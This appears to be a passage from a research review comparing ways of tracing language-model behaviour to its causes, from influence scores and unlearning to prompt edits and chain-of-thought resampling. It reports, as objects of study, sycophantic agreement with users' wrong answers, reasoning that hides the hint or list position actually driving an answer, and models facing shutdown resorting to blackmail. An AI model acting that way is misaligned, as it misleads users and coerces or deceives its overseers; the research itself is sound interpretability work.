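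Individual documents generally had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained, and their influence varied less from question to question. For the larger model, however, influence on reasoning was slightly more concentrated in the top documents. Documents can have less influence on a reasoning answer and still supply a larger share of the total. Suppose the total influence on a factual answer is 10, of which the top 1% of documents supply 2, and the total for a reasoning answer is 4, of which the top 1% supply 1. The top documents then have half as much influence on the reasoning answer, but they supply 25% of the total instead of 20%. Ruis and colleagues had expected factual answers to depend on fewer documents. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, though they also say that the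 difference in concentration could be noise.

Code was important for all the mathematical tasks. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, appeared about ten times as often among the most influential documents as in the training data, and other code about twice as often. Both were also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less probable, so the scores don't support simply adding more code. The researchers did not determine which properties of code help and which harm.

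Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models combine methods from related documents and do not retrieve the answers. This is the most specific claim about a reasoning procedure in any of these studies, but it rests mainly on estimates of influence. When they retrained a 7-billion-parameter model without influential fine-tuning examples, its accuracy fell more than after random removal, which supports using the scores for fine-tuning. But nobody retrained the original models without the documents that explain slopes, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the models needed those documents or how much accuracy they would have lost. Deleting only the 20 explanations the researchers found would probably change little, since the rest of the pretraining data must contain many more. To test the claim, researchers would have to remove the method wherever it appears and leave other mathematics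 in place.

The sample may also have missed rare documents that contain the exact steps and that the models rely on, which would support the opposite conclusion. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the relevance of the documents they did find supports their view.

### Grouping 5.7 million documents

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) looked for the text that teaches a model to predict how people feel or what they will do next. Such text is harder to recognise than text that shows mathematical methods. They studied OLMo3-7B, whose training data is public, and used classifiers to sort documents by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 groups such as "literature, customer support". They then drew up to 10,000 documents from each group, 5.68 million in all, and scored them with TrackStar.

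The researchers grouped the documents because a single document's score is too noisy to interpret. If the errors in the scores are independent, averaging 10,000 of them makes the error 100 times smaller. Fixing the groups in advance also prevents researchers from reading the top documents and then choosing whatever description fits. But averaging can't remove an error that affects a whole group, such as the method's tendency to favour short texts.

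The researchers used four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA asks about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge asks about scientific problems that need several steps. The other two, taken from a collection of exam questions called MMLU, cover knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology. Training data on literature, social life and customer support had a positive influence on SocialIQA but not on the other three tests, where technical documentation had the strongest positive influence. The social-science test had more in common with the two science tests than with SocialIQA.

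One unusual group, customer-support pages about literature, strongly affects this contrast. The researchers rescaled the scores for each test to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the 576 groups. On this scale, the customer-support group scored 16 for SocialIQA. The squares of the 576 scores for each test add up to 576, so this group accounts for $16^2/576$, or 44%, of the variation in SocialIQA scores. It also scored $-7.3$ and $-5.8$ on the two MMLU tests, which lowers their correlations with SocialIQA by about 0.20 and 0.16. Matlin and colleagues report that SocialIQA's correlation with each of the other tests was at most 0.22, while those tests correlated with one another at 0.53 or more. They take this as confirmation that no single group explains the difference. Recalculating the correlations without the customer-support group would be a better check.

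The map also depends on treating all groups as equally large. An average score describes a typical document from a group, not the group's total contribution to training. When the researchers weighted the groups by the amount of text they contain, technical pages and tutorials made the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA. Software tutorials as a whole may therefore contribute more to social reasoning than literary dialogue because there are so many of them, even if a page of dialogue contributes more than a page of a tutorial.

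### Unlearning as a causal check

Retraining OLMo3-7B without a group of documents would mean repeating pretraining on trillions of tokens. Matlin and colleagues instead used unlearning, which continues training the finished model to raise its loss on chosen documents while keeping the loss low on others. For each topic and test, they unlearned the 200 most influential documents and compared the result with unlearning 200 random documents on the same topic. With 24 topics and three seeds, this gave 72 comparisons for each test. The table shows the median extra drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from unlearning the influential documents rather than the random ones.

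| Test | Extra loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.6 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.6 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.3 | −0.4 to −0.1 |

Only SocialIQA shows a clear effect in the predicted direction, and even this result is hard to interpret because any unlearning easily damaged SocialIQA. When the researchers unlearned documents chosen for their influence on ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell by an average of 0.3 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.8 on SocialIQA. In another comparison, unlearning influential literature documents damaged SocialIQA 8.6 times as much as it damaged the other tests on average. For random literature documents, the ratio was 11.6. The influential documents seem to matter more for SocialIQA than random ones, but the damage wasn't especially specific to social reasoning. The ARC-Challenge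 result is also weak evidence about its influential documents, because hardly anything the researchers did changed that score.

The comparison also tests the ranking of documents within a topic, not the map of topics. A test of the map would check whether forgetting literature harms SocialIQA more than forgetting other subjects does. When the researchers made the model forget 2,000 documents on one topic at a time, education and jobs did the most damage on average over the four tests. Forgetting most topics had no larger effect than forgetting documents chosen at random from the whole collection.

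Unlearning a document differs from removing it from the training data, because unlearning trains the model to predict the document badly, which can disrupt anything else that uses the same weights. It shows what the finished model is sensitive to, and only indirectly what the model would have learned without the text. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace* (2026), an article from the institute that develops OLMo, reports the successful test on literature but not the weak results for the other benchmarks. It does warn against concluding that more literature would produce better social reasoning. The Georgia Tech study supports the modest claim that social and scientific reasoning are sensitive to different kinds of text, but it doesn't identify the steps the model follows in either.

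### Training on procedures without facts

Direct experiments avoid these problems. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained first on abstract sequences generated by explicit algorithms, then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The first stage helped the models learn more from the second in several domains. An earlier paper, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), found that particular types of procedural data improved particular algorithmic skills.

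Since such sequences contain no facts about the world, the improvement can't come from stored answers. These experiments are stronger evidence than influence scores that models can learn something reusable from procedures. They don't show that ordinary models learn mathematics this way, because web pages that explain slopes also contain words, facts and worked answers.

### Facts that appear only once

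In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) changed the share of training examples whose content appears only once. They call such content a monofact. The idea comes from a statistical rule for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%.

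Earlier theory used the same rule to explain hallucination. A model whose probabilities match the frequencies in the world has to give some probability to statements it has never seen, and most unseen statements are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues add that some are plausible and may be true, and count a true one as a discovery. Suppose a plausible unseen statement is true with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Let $\mu$ be the monofact rate, $c$ the model's calibration error (the mismatch between its probabilities and the real frequencies), and $\rho$ the share of its unseen statements that are not even plausible. Leaving out terms that shrink in large samples, the expected rate of discovery lies between

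$$\alpha(1-\rho)(\mu-c)\quad\text{and}\quad\beta(\mu+c).$$

For example, with $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=0.5$, $\rho=0.5$, $\mu=0.4$ and $c=0.05$, between 3.5% and 22.5% of the model's statements would be discoveries. Raising the monofact rate raises both limits, but it also allows more false statements, because a model can't distinguish true plausible statements from false ones with certainty.

To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, on sets with monofact rates from 0 to 100%. In one task, the model had to give the exact formula of a material from its chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of its crystal structure. A monofact here was a combination of elements that appeared in only one training example. The test materials first appeared in a public database after the training data was collected. In the other task, the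 model had to find the single edit to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types.

Discoveries rose steadily with the monofact rate in both tasks and both models. This held whether gpt-oss-20b reasoned more or less before answering, although more reasoning led to more discoveries overall. Hallucinations also rose with the monofact rate on held-out materials from the same database snapshot as the training data. The trend disappeared when the researchers repeated the second stage of fine-tuning on the same examples three or five times. They attribute this to calibration error, which grew with the monofact rate when examples were repeated.

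A training set with more monofacts usually covers more combinations of elements, so variety might explain the result. The researchers therefore built sets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 combinations, and discoveries still rose with the monofact rate. The number of combinations therefore can't be the only cause, but these sets also differ in how many examples each combination has. At a rate of zero, each combination has two examples. At 40%, 4,000 combinations have one example each and the remaining 1,000 have six each. Some of the improvement could come from the combinations with six examples, which show the model how materials made of the same elements differ.

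The experiments are strong evidence that the data caused the change. But a discovery in this study is an exact match with a recorded answer, which alone doesn't show how the model found it. The model may have learned a better rule for combining elements, or it may have become more willing to propose formulas it had never seen. The rise in hallucinations suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

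Models trained only on the DNA task did poorly on materials regardless of the monofact rate in their training data, so they had not learned a general method of discovery. When the researchers mixed DNA examples into the materials training, a higher monofact rate among the DNA examples generally helped with materials, though unevenly.

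## How the method compares with other ways of probing behaviour

Uzunoglu and colleagues showed that a data change led to more discoveries, but their experiment couldn't show how the model arrived at any particular one. To explain a single answer, researchers usually need to examine the prompt, the model's written reasoning or its internal activity instead of changing the training data. There are also quicker ways to look for the training data responsible. These methods are easiest to compare when applied to the same behaviour.

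Suppose a user asks what happens at the boundaries between tectonic plates, mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, and suggests the answer "tidal waves and sedimentation". The right answer is earthquakes and volcanoes, but the model agrees with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied this case and hundreds like it. To rule out ignorance, Duszenko first asked the model each question ten times without the conversation and kept only the questions it usually got right.

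### Changing the prompt

The simplest test, masking, is to delete part of the prompt and ask again. If the model answers correctly without the suggestion but still errs without the sad story about the tsunami, the suggestion caused the error. Masking has the same weakness as removing training examples. If the suggestion and the story are each enough to cause the error, deleting only one changes nothing. Deleting text can also leave an odd prompt, which may itself change the model's answer.

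A graded edit keeps the prompt natural and varies one property in steps, such as how sure the user sounds. Penzel and Denzler did this for their cat and dog classifiers, using an image editor with adjustable strength. As they darkened the fur of a light-coloured dog, the predictions of both classifiers trained on biased data changed, while the unbiased one kept predicting "dog". The steps in between matter because an effect can reverse, which comparing only the first and last pictures would miss. For example, a classifier's estimate of a person's age might rise as their hair turns from brown to grey, then fall as it turns white, since some young people bleach their hair.

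For the biased classifiers, Penzel and Denzler's score predicted with 82% to 84% accuracy whether changing the fur colour would change the output. The best of six methods that highlight important regions of a picture reached 68%. The comparison favours graded edits, because Penzel and Denzler calculate their score from the classifier's outputs during the edit. Still, highlighted regions show only where the classifier found something, not whether colour, shape or texture mattered. Graded edits can show this, but only for properties that somebody has thought to test.

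Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the search for revealing edits. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

1. It collects 30 responses from the model under study to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviours. For each one, it writes a yes/no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
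3. The investigator tries 5 to 15 edits of the prompt and collects new responses to each. Another model answers the yes/no question for every response.
4. A judge rates how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but 26 of 30 responses gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses made such a mistake. The error was just as common when the function appeared without the surrounding code, and 73% of responses still made it when a comment explained what the inputs did. The misleading names were therefore the main cause. An investigation like this costs about $2, not counting the computation for the model under study.

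Thirty responses are enough to detect only large effects. With that many, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 9 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 13 points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as effective if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, counted it as ineffective if the rate moved by at most 15, and left out the edits in between.

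The researchers then used these results to test three interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use a tool that reads the model's internal activity. The tools were a sparse autoencoder and two models trained to describe the activity in words or answer questions about it. The chance that Claude gave an effective edit a higher probability than an ineffective one was 0.814 without a tool and between 0.808 and 0.812 with one. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and two of them made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions clearly worse.

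The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed. The tool that describes activity in words explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 3 of 479 cases. Its descriptions were sometimes misleading. Gemma once requested data on a Twitch channel the user hadn't named, copying the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The tool's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

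This result covers only tools that read a model's activity. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that edit it, because these come close to running the experiment whose outcome they are supposed to predict. Every case also had a clean prompt edit that settled the question, but developers need the tools most when no such edit exists, for instance to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. Despite these limits, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. Some of them work at Anthropic, which often uses such tools to evaluate its own models.

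Another test shows that reading the transcript can't replace editing the prompt. It used Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, with the user's own opinion added, and looked at 300 cases in which Qwen3-8B agreed with the user. In half of them, the opinion had changed the model's verdict, and in the other half the model reached the same verdict without it. When asked why the model had reached its verdict, Claude Opus 4.8 attributed it to the user's opinion every time. Qwen3-8B, asked about its own verdict, mentioned the opinion about 1% of the time. Both were therefore right in about half the cases, which is no better than guessing. Deleting the opinion and collecting a few more responses shows directly whether it changed the verdict.

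Training can improve a model's predictions of its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the outcomes of about 37,000 prompt edits, then asked it whether removing the opinion from a prompt would change its verdict. It answered yes in 82% of the cases where the verdict would change and 9% of those where it wouldn't. Before training, it had answered yes every time. In a separate test, another model trained on the same kind of outcomes predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did, so there was no sign that Qwen3-8B had privileged access to its own workings.

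### Resampling the written reasoning

A prompt edit can also expose a false explanation in a model's chain of thought. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14, and it wrote in its reasoning that *Phineas and Ferb* had been a big hit. It chose this show in all 30 responses when the show was first in the list but in only 4 of 30 when it was last, so position mattered far more than a reader would gather from the reasoning. Still, a model reads its own reasoning as it continues, so the text can influence the answer even when it leaves out the original cause.

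Early tests, such as those in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model write the alternatives itself. To test a sentence $S_i$, they kept the text before it and had the model continue from there 100 times, each time with a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. They kept the continuations in which $T_i$ had a different meaning and compared their final answers, $A'$, with the answers, $A$, from 100 continuations that included the original sentence:

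$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions diverge. If there are only two possible answers, and the model is right 50% of the time without the sentence and 90% with it, the sentence's importance is $0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx0.51$.

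In 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were more important on average than sentences that did calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first, which led to 19. The later calculations were also necessary, but they were largely determined by this plan. Forcing the model to answer right after the thirteenth sentence would have hidden that sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the calculations.

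Duszenko applied the method to sycophancy, with 20 continuations per sentence. In the tsunami example, the model at first favoured the right answer by about 220 to 1. After its fifth sentence, which mentioned the destroyed village, the model favoured the user's answer by about 11 to 1. For one 8-billion-parameter model, 87% of sycophantic responses and 13% of correct ones contained at least one sentence that changed accuracy by 50 points or more.

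Duszenko concludes that sycophancy depends on single decisive sentences while correct reasoning is spread over many. The model's starting accuracy could explain much of this difference. A model that starts with an 80% chance of being right can gain only 20 points on the way to a correct answer, but it must lose most of the 80 to end up wrong. The counts are also puzzling, because accuracy can't fall by 50 points more than twice unless it recovers in between. Yet the 509 responses contained 1,462 sentences that supposedly lowered accuracy by at least 50 points, or almost three each, and only 360 that raised it by as much.

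Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found several reasons why a written step may not be the cause of an answer. When they removed a step, the model often wrote something similar later, so they had to resample until the idea no longer reappeared. They used this procedure on responses in which models facing shutdown resorted to blackmail. Removing declarations that survival came first, which look like a motive, had almost no effect on the decision, while removing plans had a larger effect.

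A cause can also influence the reasoning without being mentioned in it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They picked 40 responses that followed the hint without mentioning it, moved the first few sentences of each into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Some increase was inevitable because they had chosen reasoning that ended in that answer, but the increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, and the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint. A user's wrong suggestion could work the same way, in which case a search for one decisive sentence would find nothing.

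Macar and colleagues also found that sentences written by hand or copied from other responses usually changed decisions less than sentences the model itself had produced at that point. Inserting mistakes, as in the 2023 tests, may therefore make the reasoning look less important than it is.

### Searching the training data directly

Resampling can show when the model gave in to the user, but not why it tends to do so. To learn why, a researcher has to look at the training data, and the easiest way is to search it. A keyword search for "you're right" would find many examples of agreement, and a probe or a language-model judge could also find sycophantic answers that don't use those words. All three methods select examples that resemble the behaviour. This worked for the risky financial advice in Rosser and Lee's control but not for most everyday chatbot habits.

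Ordinary influence scores have a related problem, because they are based on the wording of one particular answer. Training examples about tsunamis could score highly for the tectonic plates answer without having anything to do with agreeing. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general behaviour measure. A probe can supply a direction $v$ in the model's internal activity that represents a concept such as sycophancy. The measure is the activity along that direction, $b(\theta)=v\cdot a(x,\theta)$, where $a$ is the activity on a test input $x$. The rest of the calculation, including the Hessian, is unchanged.

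They also derived two shortcuts by replacing the Hessian and other parts of the formula with simpler terms. For a training prompt $x$ with the target $y$, projection difference compares the activity on the target with the activity on the model's own answer, $y'$:

$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big].$$

The vector filter leaves out the second term, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. Without that term, though, the filter can give a high score to an example that teaches the model nothing new. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, projection difference 142 and the vector filter 57. At those rates, 25,000 examples would take about 8 hours with Concept Influence and 24 minutes with the vector filter.

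Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on four fine-tuning datasets, each half normal and half bad, by removing the top-ranked examples and retraining. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence and projection difference both beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The shortcuts were unreliable when the bad examples didn't resemble the trait. Wrong answers to school mathematics problems can make a model more "evil", but the vector filter, one of the shortcuts, sometimes completely failed to find them. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend the slower methods when the training examples differ greatly from the situations in which the behaviour appears.

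Such tests rely on planted examples because, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out, real training sets don't come with known causes of a model's behaviour. Kowal and colleagues also tried a real set of conversations. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, 67, and an "evil" score of 0.8. However, the untuned model's "evil" score was already low, so training on a random 5% might have kept it low too.

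### Choosing a method

The table sets these methods beside retraining. A false positive blames something that didn't matter, and a false negative misses something that did.

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Cost per hypothesis | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Which part of this prompt mattered? | The model's answers | A few answers | The gap itself confuses the model | Another part of the prompt has the same effect |
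| Graded edits | How does the answer vary with one property? | The model's answers | A few answers per step | The edit also changes another property | Nobody thought of the right property |
| Counterfactual prompts (CHIVE) | Which edit of this prompt changes the behaviour? | The model's answers | 30 answers, plus about 15 cents for the investigator | The edit changes several things at once | The effect is too small for 30 answers |
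| Tools that read internal activity | Which concepts are active? | The model's internal activity | A few queries | The concept is active but has no effect | The output doesn't mention the cause |
| Resampling the reasoning | Which written step changed the answer? | The ability to continue partial reasoning | About 100 continuations per sentence | The step only passes on an influence from the prompt | The idea returns later, or many steps share the effect |
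| Keyword search, probe or judge | Which examples resemble the behaviour? | The training data, and internal activity for a probe | Up to about a minute per 1,000 examples for a probe | The example taught the model nothing new | The cause looks nothing like the behaviour |
| Influence scores, including Concept Influence | Which examples would shift the behaviour if they counted slightly more? | The training data and the weights | About 20 minutes per 1,000 examples, plus the Hessian | Retraining without the example changes nothing | Many examples teach the same thing |
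| Data change and retraining | Which data did the behaviour depend on? | The training data and the training process | Several training runs per version | Seed noise, or a side effect of the change | The remaining data teach the same thing |

Changing the prompt is better than changing the training data for finding out what in a particular prompt caused a particular answer. It takes seconds, and it tests the model that gave the answer instead of a retrained one.

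Changing the training data is the only direct way to test where the model learned to agree with users. One model might have learned it from preference data in which people favoured answers that agreed with them, and another from conversations in its pretraining text. Both could respond the same way when the suggestion is removed from the prompt, so editing the prompt would not tell them apart. Searches and influence scores can suggest which examples to change, but finding out whether those examples mattered requires changing them and retraining. Penzel and Denzler could say why their biased classifiers relied on fur colour because they had created the bias in the training data themselves.

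The two kinds of experiment work well together because a prompt edit can measure how a data change affects behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time when the user suggests it and 10% of the time otherwise, so the suggestion adds 50 percentage points. A developer then swaps the preference pairs in which the accepted answer agreed with a mistake, and retrains with several seeds. If the rates become 30% and 10%, the suggestion adds only 20 points, and the swapped pairs probably taught much of the sycophancy. If they become 60% and 40%, the suggestion again adds 20 points, but the main change is that the model now gives the wrong answer more often without the suggestion.
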